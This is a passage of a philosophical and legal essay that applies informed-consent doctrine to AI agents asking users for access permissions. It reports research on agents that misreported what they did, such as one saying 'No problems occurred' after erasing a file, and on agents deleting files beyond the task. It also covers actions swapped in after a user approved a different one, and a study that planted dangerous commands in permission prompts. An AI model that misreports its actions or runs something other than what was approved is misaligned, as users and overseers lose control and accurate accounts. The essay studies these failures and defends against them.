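American law is less settled. The Encyclopedia entry reports that the professional standard has lost much of its influence in US courts, but Hall (2024), in *Informed Consent in the Restatement of Medical Malpractice*, finds the states split almost evenly between the professional and reasonable person standards, with no clear trend. Hall helped to draft the American Law Institute's summary of malpractice law, which presents both standards without choosing between them. He hopes they are converging, since medical schools now teach doctors to begin with the patient's concerns. Even under the professional standard, the summary requires doctors to explain the general nature and purpose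 of a treatment and to answer relevant questions truthfully.

Applying these standards to Dana extends them to a new setting, where they would protect her to different degrees. The professional standard would give her very little protection, because companies that sell AI agents have had only a few years to develop a custom, and if most of them disclose almost nothing, the standard would require almost nothing. Under the reasonable person standard, the vendor would have to say that the role allows deletion. The individual standard could require more if, for example, Dana's firm is in a legal dispute and must preserve its old records, and the agent has read emails about it. The deletion of duplicate files would then matter to Dana, though it wouldn't to most account managers.

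The judges in *Canterbury v Spence* thought a doctor could hardly know what matters to a particular patient. An agent that has spent months in a firm's mailbox may have plenty of evidence of what matters to that firm, so the main practical objection to the individual standard is weaker here. But a vendor that had to discover what each customer cares about would have a reason to read more of their mail, and could use what it learned to win their approval. It seems better to require the vendor to use the information its agent already has than to have the agent look for more.

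The philosopher Eric Chwang argues that even the reasonable person standard is the wrong test for validity. In his view, valid consent depends on what someone needs to know to decide, though there may be other, more general reasons to tell people what they would merely want to know. Dana might like to know which programming language the agent uses, but she can decide without knowing it.

### Silence as a kind of fraud

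In both *Canterbury v Spence* and *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, a patient sought damages in negligence for an injury. Under the *Canterbury* rule, a patient whose doctor kept quiet about a risk has a claim only if the risk materialises and a prudent person who had known of it would have refused. If the vendor concealed the power to delete and the agent never deleted anything, Dana's firm would have no claim under that rule, but the vendor may still have lacked permission.

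Bromwich and Millum compare two imaginary drug trials. In both, the drug has four risks, A, B, C and D. One researcher knows only of A and B, and nobody could have expected her to know more. She discloses both and adds that there may be unknown risks. Her participant understands and agrees, and his consent looks valid. The other researcher also knows of C, but she tells her participant exactly the same thing. He too understands and agrees, but his consent looks invalid.

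The difference is hard to explain. Both participants are competent, and nobody has threatened either of them. They also understand the same things, since they have heard the same words. A missing fact about the drug can't explain the difference either, because neither of them has heard about D. The only difference is in what the researcher knows but does not say. The researcher who keeps quiet about C takes over part of the participant's decision by choosing which facts he considers, much as a thief takes over part of a victim's decision by threatening him. The researcher who doesn't know about C has no such control.

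Bromwich and Millum call it fraudulent disclosure when someone asking for permission voluntarily withholds or misrepresents a fact that she knows and has reason to believe would count for or against the decision. She need not mean any harm, so the idea is broader than legal fraud. In 1963, researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients and described the injection as a skin test. They avoided the word "cancer" because they thought it would frighten people needlessly. Their worry was evidence that the word might lead a patient to refuse, so they made the same mistake as Mrs Montgomery's obstetrician.

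Software companies can easily get such evidence. Suppose a vendor tests two versions of its request on a thousand customers each, finds that more customers approve the one without the word "delete", and adopts it. The vendor now has evidence that the word affects the decision, so on Bromwich and Millum's account it has no excuse for leaving it out.

One could object that the silent researcher's consent form fails because it is misleading. Listing two risks and then adding "there may be unknown risks" strongly suggests that she has named all the known ones, so the fault might be the implied falsehood rather than the silence. A second objection is that control comes in degrees, and withholding a minor fact may not reduce it enough to invalidate the consent. Bromwich and Millum leave open how much loss of control invalidates consent, although they hold that withholding relevant facts without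 good reason is wrong in any case. So a vendor that omits a small fact might wrong Dana and still have her permission.

People may also have good reasons to keep some facts private. In Bromwich and Millum's example, a participant who refuses to help adulterers asks whether the researchers have been faithful to their partners. The researcher need not answer, but she must make clear that she is withholding something, so that he can decide whether to take part without knowing it. A vendor could likewise decline to reveal the details of its security arrangements, provided it said so. But it could not promise the developer to keep the model's failure rate secret and then tell customers that the promise prevents it from answering. Bromwich and Millum conclude that a researcher who signs such a contract about a drug's risks had no right to sign it, even if she is open about it.

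### Whose knowledge counts?

A researcher who asks for consent can disclose what she knows, but when an AI agent asks, the relevant facts may be spread across the developer's test results, the vendor's records of other customers, and whatever the agent has recorded about this account.

Suppose the developer's tests showed that the model sometimes deletes original files without checking that the compressed copies can be opened. If the vendor's staff read this in the developer's documentation and the request to Dana omits it, the vendor is like the researcher who hides risk C. It makes no difference that the staff never told the agent, because the vendor is making the request and controls what its agent sends.

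If the vendor's staff never read the documentation, whether the permission is valid depends on why they didn't. Bromwich and Millum describe a researcher who has not heard of a risk that most of her colleagues know about. She has failed in a professional duty to keep up and has wronged the participant, but her ignorance gives her no control over his decision, so his consent may still be valid. If she deliberately avoids finding out, she does gain that control. So a careless vendor might keep its permission, but one that leaves the documentation unread so that it has nothing to disclose would not.

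If the developer also kept its results from the vendor, the vendor is like the researcher who honestly knows only of A and B, and Dana's permission to the vendor may be valid. But if the developer relies on the same permission, for example to train on the firm's files, its failure to disclose the results counts against it. Because consent is given to someone in particular, a single click could give valid permission to one company but not the other. No court seems to have drawn this conclusion, which depends on extending an argument about medical research to a chain of companies.

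It is harder to say whether the agent's own information counts as the vendor's knowledge. A language model holds so much general information that, if all of it counted, no vendor could ever plead ignorance. A narrower rule would count only what the agent recorded while working on the request. If its working notes list the firm's tax folder among the files to remove, and it then sends Dana a message about "clearing out old data", the vendor can hardly say the fact was unavailable. It is doubtful that a program can withhold anything voluntarily, but the vendor chose to let the program write its requests.

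An agent often lacks the information that the person needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines public reports of agents that had misused the files on people's computers. In 68% of the reports that showed how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. One agent reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. Even an honest message from such an agent may leave out the most important fact. The vendor's duty to find out what an action would do then matters more than its duty to disclose, since the vendor could test the action on a copy of the files before asking anyone to approve it.

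### Risks that nobody knows about

Neither of Bromwich and Millum's participants hears about risk D, and this does not invalidate the consent of the one whose researcher was honest. If consent had to cover every true fact about the future, nobody could consent to anything new. So if the agent does something to Dana's account that the vendor, the developer and the agent's own records gave no reason to expect, that does not retroactively invalidate her permission. Whether her permission covers that act is a separate question.

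There is a good case for telling the customer that the agent may act in ways the vendor did not expect. The vendor knows that it cannot reliably predict the agent's behaviour, and many customers would weigh that fact. On Bromwich and Millum's account, hiding it would be fraudulent disclosure. Both of the researchers they describe give a warning of this kind.

The objection to such a warning is that it tells Dana nothing she can use. "AI can make mistakes" is true of every agent and every request, so it gives her no reason to approve one request and refuse another, and she will soon stop noticing it. A vendor can also use the warning as cover for a fault it knows about. The researcher who concealed risk C did say that there might be unknown risks, but her participant's consent was still invalid. By the same reasoning, a general warning at the bottom of a screen does not excuse a vendor that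 knows about a particular fault. *Can AI be Consentful?*, which deals mostly with personal data, goes further and argues that people cannot give informed consent to outputs that nobody can foresee. Pistilli and Trevelin give the example of a voice actor who agrees to narrate audiobooks and whose synthetic voice could later endorse a politician.

I think the objection defeats the vague warning but leaves room for a specific one.

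The vendor can tell Dana how many accounts like hers the agent has worked on, how often it has deleted something it should have kept, and whether anyone has tested it on an account of this size. If nobody has, telling her so still gives her definite information.

The risks of access are also easier to disclose than those of an untried drug. Nobody can list everything the drug might do to a body, but the permission system limits what an agent can do with a role. The vendor may have no idea how likely the agent is to delete the customer records, but it knows that the role would allow it. Dana can decide whether to accept that possibility without knowing the odds.

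### What a request for access should state

The following list applies the reasoning of the courts, the regulators, and Bromwich and Millum to requests from AI agents, though none of them developed that reasoning for this purpose.

- The action. Consent covers an act under a description, so the description has to be accurate and plain. "Manage storage" could mean almost anything, while "move, compress and delete files" tells Dana what she would be allowing.
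- Its effects. The name of an action may reveal little about what will change. Deleting 12,000 duplicate photographs and deleting 12,000 signed contracts are the same action, and Dana would care very much which it was.
- The purpose. Hall's draft requires doctors to explain the purpose of a treatment in every state, and the ICO treats consent to one use of data as no consent to another. A stated purpose also lets the granter check the request against it. Dana can see that removing duplicates would cut the bill, and that reading the payroll would not.
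- Who is asking. Dana needs to know which company will rely on her permission, and she might look harder at a request from one that earns more when the agent does more.
- What else the access makes possible. The requester is well placed to know how far a role goes beyond the task, and some of the extra possibilities are far from obvious. *Can AI be Consentful?* recalls that the American retailer Target worked out from purchases such as vitamins and unscented products which of its customers were pregnant, which few of them would have expected.
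- Whether it can be undone. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* the judges said that the significance of a risk depends on how its occurrence would affect the patient's life, as well as on its size. A one in a hundred chance of losing files is a nuisance if there is a backup and may ruin a small firm if there isn't.

Doctors must also tell patients about the alternatives to a treatment, including no treatment, which suggests one more item to disclose. Under Hall's draft, doctors need only say that the important alternatives exist and describe their basic nature. He reports that courts almost always enforce the duty where the omitted alternative was less invasive than the treatment the doctor recommended. An agent that asks for the power to delete should likewise mention if a role without that power would be enough for, say, half the job.

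A long list can be hard to understand. The judges in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* warned doctors against bombarding patients with technical information, and the Encyclopedia entry points out that a consent form can be so complete that nobody can follow it. But all these items can fit in under fifty words. Under the vendor's name, the message to Dana might read: "If you agree, your storage agent will delete 12,000 duplicate photographs to cut your bill by a third. You can restore them for 30 days. The role would also let it delete any other file. Without deletion, it could save about half as much."

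The rest could go behind a link. The philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill, whose view the Encyclopedia entry reports, argue that people need only ready access to the information in case they suspect abuse. That seems reasonable for technical details, but not for facts that the vendor has reason to think would change the customer's answer. Bromwich and Millum say that a requester must give people a fair opportunity to understand, and must take account of evidence about how they misunderstand. If its records show that hardly anyone opens the link, the vendor cannot rely on it to tell customers about deletion. Whether Dana reads the message, and how much of it she must understand, are separate questions.

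### What the prompts show

AI agents now ordinarily ask for permission through prompts. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that 15 of the 21 agent systems they examined asked users for approval while the agent worked. The best evidence about what the prompts contain comes from Zhong and colleagues, who collected 290 public reports, dated between February 2024 and March 2026, of agents deleting, overwriting or leaking files, or showing a weakness that could lead to this.

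In 31 of the reports, part of the cause was a prompt that showed the command but not its effect. In one, a user had asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a string of linked commands full of symbols and offered to stop asking about commands of that type in future. A plain sentence could have described this tiny change. Short commands can be even less informative. A request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever is written in that file.

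The command may be a fair description for a programmer who has time to read it carefully. For anyone else, it resembles a case that Bromwich and Millum describe, in which a researcher uses medical jargon to explain a drug to Tiffani, who has Parkinson's disease. The explanation is accurate, but he has reason to believe that she cannot follow it, so Bromwich and Millum think her consent would be invalid if she signed. The "setup.py" prompt has a different fault, because even an expert who understood it perfectly would not learn from it what she was permitting.

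The figure of 31 does not show how common uninformative prompts are. People mostly report harm they have noticed, and in 80 of the 290 reports the user had turned the prompts off or approved everything automatically, so there was nothing to read. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label the whole set and checked its work. Their figures on consequences are relevant to what a prompt should mention. Among the reports of actual harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% involved files outside the project the agent was working on. Of the cases where it was clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss.

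### Tying approval to the effect

A better description does not help if the agent then does something else. Anna Mohr's surgeon had valid consent to operate on one ear and operated on the other. Software can prevent this through what engineers call effect binding, in which an approval names one exact action and the system carries out only that action. European payment rules already require something similar. The code a customer enters to confirm a payment works only for the amount and recipient shown on her screen.

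In *Approve What, Exactly?* (October 2026), Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill examined ten software frameworks for running agents. In four of the eight where they could measure it, the system could carry out a different action from the one the user had approved. They then built a gateway, a separate program that the agent cannot alter, which stores the proposed action, produces the approval message from it and runs only the stored action. In their simulations, attempts to swap in a different action after approval always succeeded when the approval was not tied to a specific action, and always failed with the gateway.

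Binding does not help if the message was already wrong, so the researchers also compared two sources for its wording. Fifteen language models acted as approvers and judged 23 harmful requests and 11 similar-looking harmless ones, first from the agent's own description and then from a card that the gateway built from the actual action. In one example, the agent described an email correctly but left out an extra recipient. All 15 models approved the email based on the description and refused it based on the card. Overall, the models caught 30% of the harmful requests from the descriptions and 98% from the cards.

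The cards also led the models to refuse 16% of the harmless requests, compared with none when the models saw only the agent's description. Most of these refusals were an artifact of the test, because the researchers had put placeholder text where a real message would be and the models objected to it. Without those cases the rate would have been about 2%.

These experiments are direct evidence about the deployed agents that send their requests to another model for approval. They are only suggestive about human users, because the researchers represented people with simple programs whose error rates they had assumed. One simulated approver always believed the agent's explanation when it was on screen. With the explanation visible, 54% of attacks on that approver succeeded whether it saw the card or the agent's description. When the researchers showed the card without the explanation, the rate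 fell to 5%. It is unknown how many real people resemble that approver.

A card built from the action can list the recipients of an email or the amount of a payment, but, as the "setup.py" example shows, it cannot list what a script will do before the script has run. Zhong and colleagues' experimental file system lets the agent work on a provisional version of the files, records what changed, and asks the user at the end whether to keep the result. In 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes stayed provisional until the user decided. With this system, Dana would see a list of the files the agent has marked for deletion instead of a prediction about which ones it will delete.

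The method works only for changes that the system can hold back. An agent's reading of a password or a customer's medical history can't be undone, so the user has to decide beforehand. The file system therefore prompts the user for permission before the agent opens a sensitive file, and the prompt names the file.

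## How much must the person understand?

Suppose the vendor's message is honest and contains everything it should, but Dana clicks "Allow" without reading it, so she does not know what she has agreed to. Whether her click is valid consent depends on how much a person must understand, which is a separate question from how much the requester must disclose.

### The standard view

The traditional answer is that a person must understand everything the requester had a duty to tell her. Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich, the philosophers who devised the two drug trials with hidden and unknown risks, call this the standard view. In *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* (2021) they find it in all the major statements of research ethics. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's rules for medical research, requires doctors to make sure that people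 have understood the information before asking for their consent. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences lists 26 items that researchers must explain, and requires them to ensure that each participant has adequately understood them. The reason is that disclosing information is "pointless", as the legal scholar Alexander Capron wrote, if the person does not take in what she hears.

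Many people who join medical research fall short of this standard. Millum and Bromwich cite a 2001 study of American patients in cancer trials, in which 29% wrongly agreed that researchers had already proved the treatment on trial to be the best for their type of cancer, and another 40% were unsure. Sixty-four per cent did not recognise that taking part carried risks beyond those of ordinary treatment. Bioethicists call the underlying mistake the therapeutic misconception, in which patients confuse procedures that serve the research with care that a doctor has chosen to help them.

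If the standard view is right, much medical research goes ahead without valid consent, which most people would consider a grave wrong. Yet researchers have not halted their trials. Millum and Bromwich also describe an expert panel that agreed on the facts a person must understand before giving samples to a biobank, a store of tissue and data for future research. The organisers then showed the panel that a third of potential participants did not understand all of those facts, even after reviewing them and retaking a test on them. For several of the facts, more than 30% of the experts were unwilling to turn away people who had missed them. Many of the experts could not reconcile this with their beliefs about informed consent.

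A defender of the standard view can say that the experts gave up too soon, and that researchers should explain things better. Mantell, reporting for the science news site SciDev.Net, describes a study in Haiti in which a local social worker gave volunteers fuller explanations with visual props. Eighty per cent of them then passed a comprehension test, and the research team concluded that the usual single meeting might not be enough. The defender can add that the guidelines ask only for "adequate" understanding, so a participant would need to know roughly how likely and how bad the main side effects are, but not the exact odds of every one. But "adequate" is vague, and *An integrated conceptual framework for evaluating and improving 'understanding' in informed consent* notes that researchers have no agreed definition of understanding, which makes their studies hard to compare.

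### Is a fair chance to understand enough?

The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan rejects the standard view that valid consent requires understanding. In *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?* (2007), he argues that this view treats an ethical aspiration as a minimum standard. Researchers should hope that participants understand, but it does not follow that consent is invalid when they don't. He also objects that the standard view makes the researcher wholly responsible for the participant's understanding.

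Sreenivasan's main example is a trial that independent reviewers have approved and that offers the participant more benefit than risk. He thinks a participant who misjudges the risks can still give valid consent, because understanding matters as a way for people to protect their interests, and this trial already serves hers. Bromwich (2014), in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, replies that hardly any such trials exist. Research nearly always adds blood tests, scans or biopsies that the patient doesn't need, so it is riskier than ordinary care. In the few studies that add nothing, patients who think they are simply receiving care are right, so there is no misconception to excuse.

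Sreenivasan also suggests that when the reviewers' verdict is favourable, agreeing out of ignorance should be treated the same way as refusing out of ignorance. Bromwich thinks this overlooks what consent does. Someone who agrees out of ignorance has apparently given up a protection without knowing it, whereas someone who refuses may miss a benefit, but nobody has touched her body or property without permission.

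Bromwich rejects Sreenivasan's argument, but she and Millum accept his idea that disclosure and understanding are separate requirements. They defend it with a case they call Lazy Participant. Dawn, who has asthma, sees an advertisement for a study of how genes affect people's response to a common asthma drug. The study involves a few hospital visits and offers a free check-up, free medication and up to $260. She immediately decides to take part. The investigator, Dr Abrams, sends her a clear consent form, but she gets bored after two minutes and goes back to watching television. When they meet, she is too embarrassed to admit this, says it all seems straightforward and signs.

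On the standard view, her consent is invalid, but Bromwich and Millum think it may be valid. Dr Abrams had to give her a fair opportunity to understand. This means he had to be willing and able to explain the relevant facts in a way he reasonably thought she could follow, and had to let her know he was willing. Once he has done that, she can choose not to use the opportunity, and the decision is still hers even if it is a poor one.

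They argue that the standard view cannot explain why Dawn's ignorance would matter. Suppose that people must understand everything relevant to their choice because otherwise they do not know what they are agreeing to. Then nobody could consent to an experimental drug, because it may have undiscovered risks like D. A defender might therefore require people to understand only the relevant facts that the researcher knows. But whether Dawn knows what she is agreeing to depends on what is in her mind and what the study involves, and it is hard to see how what the researcher knows could affect that.

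Another objection is that the standard view fails to respect the people it is supposed to protect. PRIMR's *From the Director: Informed Consent, Fair Transaction and Fond Remembrance* recounts an argument by the bioethicists Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer about patients in a trial who believe that their doctor will pick the best treatment for them, when it will be assigned by chance. Miller and Wertheimer think it disrespectful to treat these patients' agreement as worthless if they have received adequate information and the trial is a good bet for them.

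### The core that nobody can skip

None of these critics thinks a person can consent while understanding nothing. Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, argue that she must understand that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. In their example, Daria asks Ezra whether she may kiss him, and he says "yes" because he thinks she asked whether he is warm enough. His "yes" is not even a token of consent, because he was answering a different question.

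On one account, what someone has consented to depends on what the two people succeeded in communicating. When a doctor asks to draw a patient's blood, both normally understand that she will put a needle in his arm and remove some blood. If he knows that she sketches in her spare time and thinks she wants to draw a picture of his blood, his agreement does not permit the needle. He must understand which protection he is giving up, but he does not need to know how the needle will feel or what the laboratory will do with the sample.

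In a harder case, Vincent agrees to a biopsy of his arm muscle. Dr Al-Bishi asks, "May I insert a needle into your arm?" Vincent imagines the thin needle that nurses use for blood tests, but she means a gun needle, which is much wider. The consent form describes it accurately and she has offered to show him the equipment, but he is squeamish and does not look. He would have refused if he had known the size.

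Millum and Bromwich say that whether Vincent consented depends on how broadly he and Dr Al-Bishi each meant the word "needle". If Vincent took it to mean any medical needle, he has consented to the gun needle, even though it surprises him. If he took it to mean the thin kind and Dr Al-Bishi meant the gun needle, they have failed to communicate and he has not consented to anything. The test can be hard to apply, because people often cannot say afterwards how broadly they understood a word. Still, it explains why surprise alone does not undo consent. A man who accepts a lift expecting a red car has still agreed to the lift if the car is white.

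The account is more permissive about risks. Millum and Bromwich describe Miguel, who has advanced lung cancer and joins an early trial of a vaccine. His oncologist carefully explains the risks, and a week after the first injection she asks if he is worried about them. Surprised, he says he is sure the vaccine is safe because she is a doctor. He seems to meet all of Millum and Bromwich's conditions, since he knew that she would inject him with an experimental vaccine and she hid nothing. Many people will find that hard to accept, because he missed the most important fact, which is that the vaccine is risky.

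### Serious risks and other options

Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, takes a position between these two. Dougherty agrees with Bromwich and Millum that a requester must take reasonable steps to inform people, and that those who choose not to learn cannot always complain afterwards. For example, when people tick a box saying they have read terms and conditions that everyone knows they haven't read, Dougherty thinks they take responsibility for what they missed if the terms are of reasonable length. But Dougherty also thinks that reasonable steps are sometimes not enough for valid consent.

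Dougherty describes a refugee trapped in a shelter that mortar fire has partly destroyed. A medic could pull him out now, with a 50% chance of paralysing him. Engineers could free him safely later, but there is a 10% chance that the shelter will collapse first and kill him. A supporting beam would hold up the roof but crush his foot. The medic and the refugee share no language, but the medic shows by gestures that he could move him, and the refugee gives a thumbs-up.

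The medic has done everything he can to explain, and the refugee knows that the medic will move him. On Millum and Bromwich's account, that appears to be enough for valid consent. Dougherty thinks the thumbs-up is not valid consent, because the refugee does not know that being moved might paralyse him or that he has other options. The medic must therefore decide as he would for an unconscious patient, by considering what is best for the refugee. On this view, valid consent requires understanding the major risks and benefits and the main alternatives, as well as the act itself.

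Someone who struggles with the details can still take responsibility for some of her ignorance. A patient who cannot follow a description of the side effects might know that they are minor but quite likely, and accept them on that basis. She cannot do the same for a serious risk unless she knows that it exists and roughly how large it is.

It is hard to say how much knowledge is enough. In a comment on a University at Buffalo discussion page, the philosopher Stephen Kershnar asks what could set the threshold. "Whatever is reasonable" only restates the question, and a threshold that varies with the stakes seems to need some further principle to set it. Dougherty answers that consent has to protect people and also let them deal with each other, so a low threshold would expose them to harm and a high one would stop them from doing things they value. This explains the threshold's purpose but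 not where it lies. Still, few people would doubt that a person must know about a 50% chance of paralysis for their consent to be valid.

Dougherty also disputes Bromwich and Millum's explanation of why disclosure matters. They say a requester who withholds facts takes control of the other person's decision. Dougherty imagines a researcher who does not hand out information sheets because she believes nobody reads them. She fails in her duty, but she neither controls nor deceives the participants. Their complaint is that she neglected to help them decide.

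### What people do with permission prompts

People were ignoring permission requests long before AI agents began to make them. Android phones used to list an app's permissions when the user installed it. A 2012 study by Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of users paid attention to the list, and that 3% of online survey respondents answered all three comprehension questions correctly. Other researchers found that people pay less attention to a warning each time they see it.

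Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of AI agents' permission prompts. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to ask users by default before running commands. An outside firm recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

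Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% among those who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also ran the same commands through its automated checker, which blocked 937, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused six that the checker had allowed.

Approval fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but testers who reached their fiftieth prompt may have been hastier to begin with. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when each person saw the planted command. The 17% figure is arguably more troubling, because even early in a session about five testers in six approved the command. Tiredness therefore cannot be the main reason people approved it.

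Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It sells the product that includes the checker, and it published the study to announce that the checker would replace most prompts by default. The testers also worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, so they stood to lose nothing if the command did damage. They knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful or may have assured them that nothing could go wrong. Some of those who approved the command may have understood it and not cared, so the approvals are weak evidence of what people understood.

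Anthropic also found that, in ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes for whole tasks. The approval rate alone proves little, since a careful person with a well-behaved agent would also approve nearly everything. Anthropic interprets the gap as evidence that people examine plans more closely. That is plausible, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with. A developer may reject one because she prefers a different design, whereas a request to list the files in a folder offers little to object to.

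In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, 61% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. These developers check the finished code more closely than some of the steps that lead to it, but a step can do harm that never shows up in the code, for example by deleting data or exposing a password.

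Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. The survey doesn't show why, but heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more approval prompts. The answers are self-reported, and the researchers recruited respondents mostly through LinkedIn and a paid survey site, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. Approving one type of action without much thought can also be sensible, as when a developer quickly approves requests to read files but studies every request to delete one.

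### The thirtieth prompt of the day

Suppose Dana's firm has set its storage agent to ask before each change. Since nine o'clock she has approved 29 requests, all to compress folders. The thirtieth is a request to permanently delete a folder of old contracts. It is plainly worded and includes a warning that there is no other copy. Dana clicks "Allow" in half a second, too fast to have read it.

On the standard view, Dana's consent is invalid because she does not understand what the vendor was required to tell her. But on this view her earlier clicks are also invalid if she had stopped reading by the tenth prompt, even though those requests were harmless and exactly what she wanted. A defender could answer that Dana had already permitted the compression when her firm hired the agent to do it, so the prompts she ignored added nothing. That answer explains why the harmless compression was permitted,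 but it implies that most of the prompts were unnecessary.

Bromwich and Millum's treatment of Dawn might seem to rescue the thirtieth click, since the vendor gave Dana a fair opportunity to understand. The comparison does not quite work. Dawn skipped the details, but she had read the advertisement and knew that she was joining an asthma study. Dana skipped the sentence that said what the agent would do. For her, the small core that everyone must understand is in doubt, and applying Millum and Bromwich's account of it to her click gives different answers depending on what she thought she was doing:

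- If she took the box for a notice about a software update and clicked to get rid of it, she has not consented to anything. She is like Ezra answering a question about the temperature.
- If she assumed that it was another request to compress a folder, she and the vendor have failed to communicate, as Vincent and Dr Al-Bishi do when he thinks of a thin needle and she means a wide one. Dana has given a token of consent, but it is invalid.
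- If she knew that she was approving whatever the agent proposed next, and accepted that it might be a deletion, her consent is careless but may be valid. She is like Vincent when he agrees to any medical needle.

Dougherty's account gives the same results in the first two cases, though Dougherty only tentatively endorses the requirement to understand the nature of an act. In the third case, the stakes would also matter. If the agent were deleting duplicate photographs that Dana could restore, she could take responsibility for not having read the message. But the permanent loss of the firm's only contracts is a serious risk that she did not know about, so her consent is probably invalid. The vendor could object that the refugee had no way to learn about his risk, whereas Dana had only to read one sentence. The cases do differ in this way, and Dougherty does not say exactly which facts a person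 may choose to ignore. But the threshold is meant to protect people from serious mistakes, and Dana is in as much danger as someone who could not read the sentence.

The second case is probably the most common. Someone who has clicked through 29 requests to compress a folder out of habit expects the next one to be the same. Her habit doesn't undermine her consent to a routine request, because she correctly assumes what the agent is proposing to do. But her consent fails when the request is unusual, which is when the prompt was supposed to help.

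Dana's consent can be invalid even though the mistake was hers. She manages the account for a living, so the owner could fairly reprimand her, and contract law usually binds people to what they sign whether or not they have read it. But Millum and Bromwich point out that a person can be to blame for giving an invalid token of consent without making it permissible for someone else to act on it. If Dana carelessly leaves the office unlocked, she has let the firm down, but a burglar still has no right to the computers.

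### When the requester knows she has stopped reading

A requester can act blamelessly on invalid consent. Miller and Wertheimer describe a woman who mishears a neighbour's request for her lawn blower as a request for her lawn mower and says yes. The neighbour has no reason to suspect a mistake and does nothing wrong by taking the blower. Millum and Bromwich add that the mistake still matters if someone can reverse its effects. If the neighbour had asked to keep the blower, the owner would have reason to ask for it back. So if Dana gives no sign that she has stopped reading, the vendor may be blameless when its agent deletes the contracts, but the firm would have good grounds to ask the vendor to restore any copy it holds.

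The vendor's position is different if it knows that the person did not read the messages. Its software can record how long each message was on the screen, and half a second is too short to read two sentences. Bromwich and Millum do allow some requesters to rely on consent from people who have plainly stopped reading. In their case of the Trusting Participant, Gabriel has joined half a dozen trials at the same medical centre and understands how research works. He tells Dr Chang that he stopped reading the consent form after a couple of paragraphs, trusts her judgement more than his own and wants to sign. She offers to explain everything, but he is not interested. Bromwich and Millum think she may accept his signature.

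If the vendor compares Dana to Gabriel, two differences matter. First, Gabriel told Dr Chang that he was relying on her judgement, but Dana has not told the vendor that she is relying on its judgement. Her firm set the agent to ask before each change so that the firm would not have to rely on the agent's judgement. Second, Dr Chang did nothing to make Gabriel less likely to understand. The vendor's agent sent Dana 29 nearly identical requests before the one that mattered, and anyone who has seen the research on prompts could predict that this would make her less likely to understand it.

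Another of their cases fits the vendor better. Dr Singh learns at a conference how common the therapeutic misconception is, but goes on enrolling patients exactly as before. Bromwich and Millum say that she fails in her duty to disclose, because she now knows that her usual explanation will mislead many of her patients. By the same reasoning, a vendor that knows how rarely people read the fiftieth prompt cannot treat it like the first. This extends their argument from people who try to understand and fail to people who have given up trying, which seems fair where the requester's own design is part of the reason they gave up.

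Dougherty reaches a similar result for a different reason. If a doctor gives an anxious patient a sedative that also makes him think less clearly and worry less about risk, and he then agrees to an operation she proposes, his consent is invalid because she helped put him in a poor position to decide. A long run of trivial prompts is much milder than a sedative, and the vendor can reply that it sent them to protect Dana, on her own firm's instructions. If the firm insisted on a prompt for every change, the vendor is less to blame for her condition. But Dougherty also holds that a requester cannot rely on consent if it knows the person consented only because they were not in a good enough position to decide, even if someone else caused the problem.

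The vendor does not have to keep explaining forever. Dougherty says that a requester who learns that someone has not understood must usually take further steps, and that what is reasonable depends on the requester's evidence. In the contracts case, the agent could hold the request until the next morning, or ask Dana to type the folder's name before it deletes the folder. If she types the name, knows that the files will be permanently deleted and says that she doesn't want to hear any more, she is much more like Gabriel, and the vendor may rely on her answer.

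These steps take little effort, so a vendor that skipped them would be hard to excuse. It might even be tempted to stop recording how long its messages stay on the screen, so that it could say it never knew. That would be no better than leaving the developer's documentation unread to have nothing to disclose, and the vendor could not plead ignorance about Dana's click.

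## Which false statements undo a permission?

Suppose Dana reads and understands the vendor's whole message, but part of it is false. A requester's silence about a known risk can already invalidate a permission, and a lie seems worse. But most people would feel differently about a vendor that falsely promised its agent could not delete files than about one that exaggerated its number of customers. Lawyers sort false statements by what they are about, and philosophers disagree about whether that is the right way to sort them.

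### Lies about what and lies about why

Fraud in the factum is deception about what a person is agreeing to. Fraud in the inducement is deception about the reasons for agreeing, by someone who describes the thing itself correctly. In *Not What I Agreed To* (2021), Tilton and Ichikawa give examples of both. Someone who signs a contract believing it is a Christmas card is a victim of fraud in the factum. Someone who knowingly signs away a house because of a lie that the bank was about to take it is a victim of fraud in the inducement.

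American contract law gives the two kinds of fraud different effects. Section 163 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, quoted in the open textbook LibreTexts' *Misrepresentation*, covers false statements about the character or essential terms of a contract. If such a statement leads someone to sign, and she neither knows what the contract really is nor has a reasonable opportunity to find out, her signature does not count as agreement. In the textbook's example, Gaston reads and approves a written contract, but Alphonse swaps it for a different one before Gaston signs, so the contract is void. The same swap is possible in software frameworks that let an agent carry out a different action from the one its user approved.

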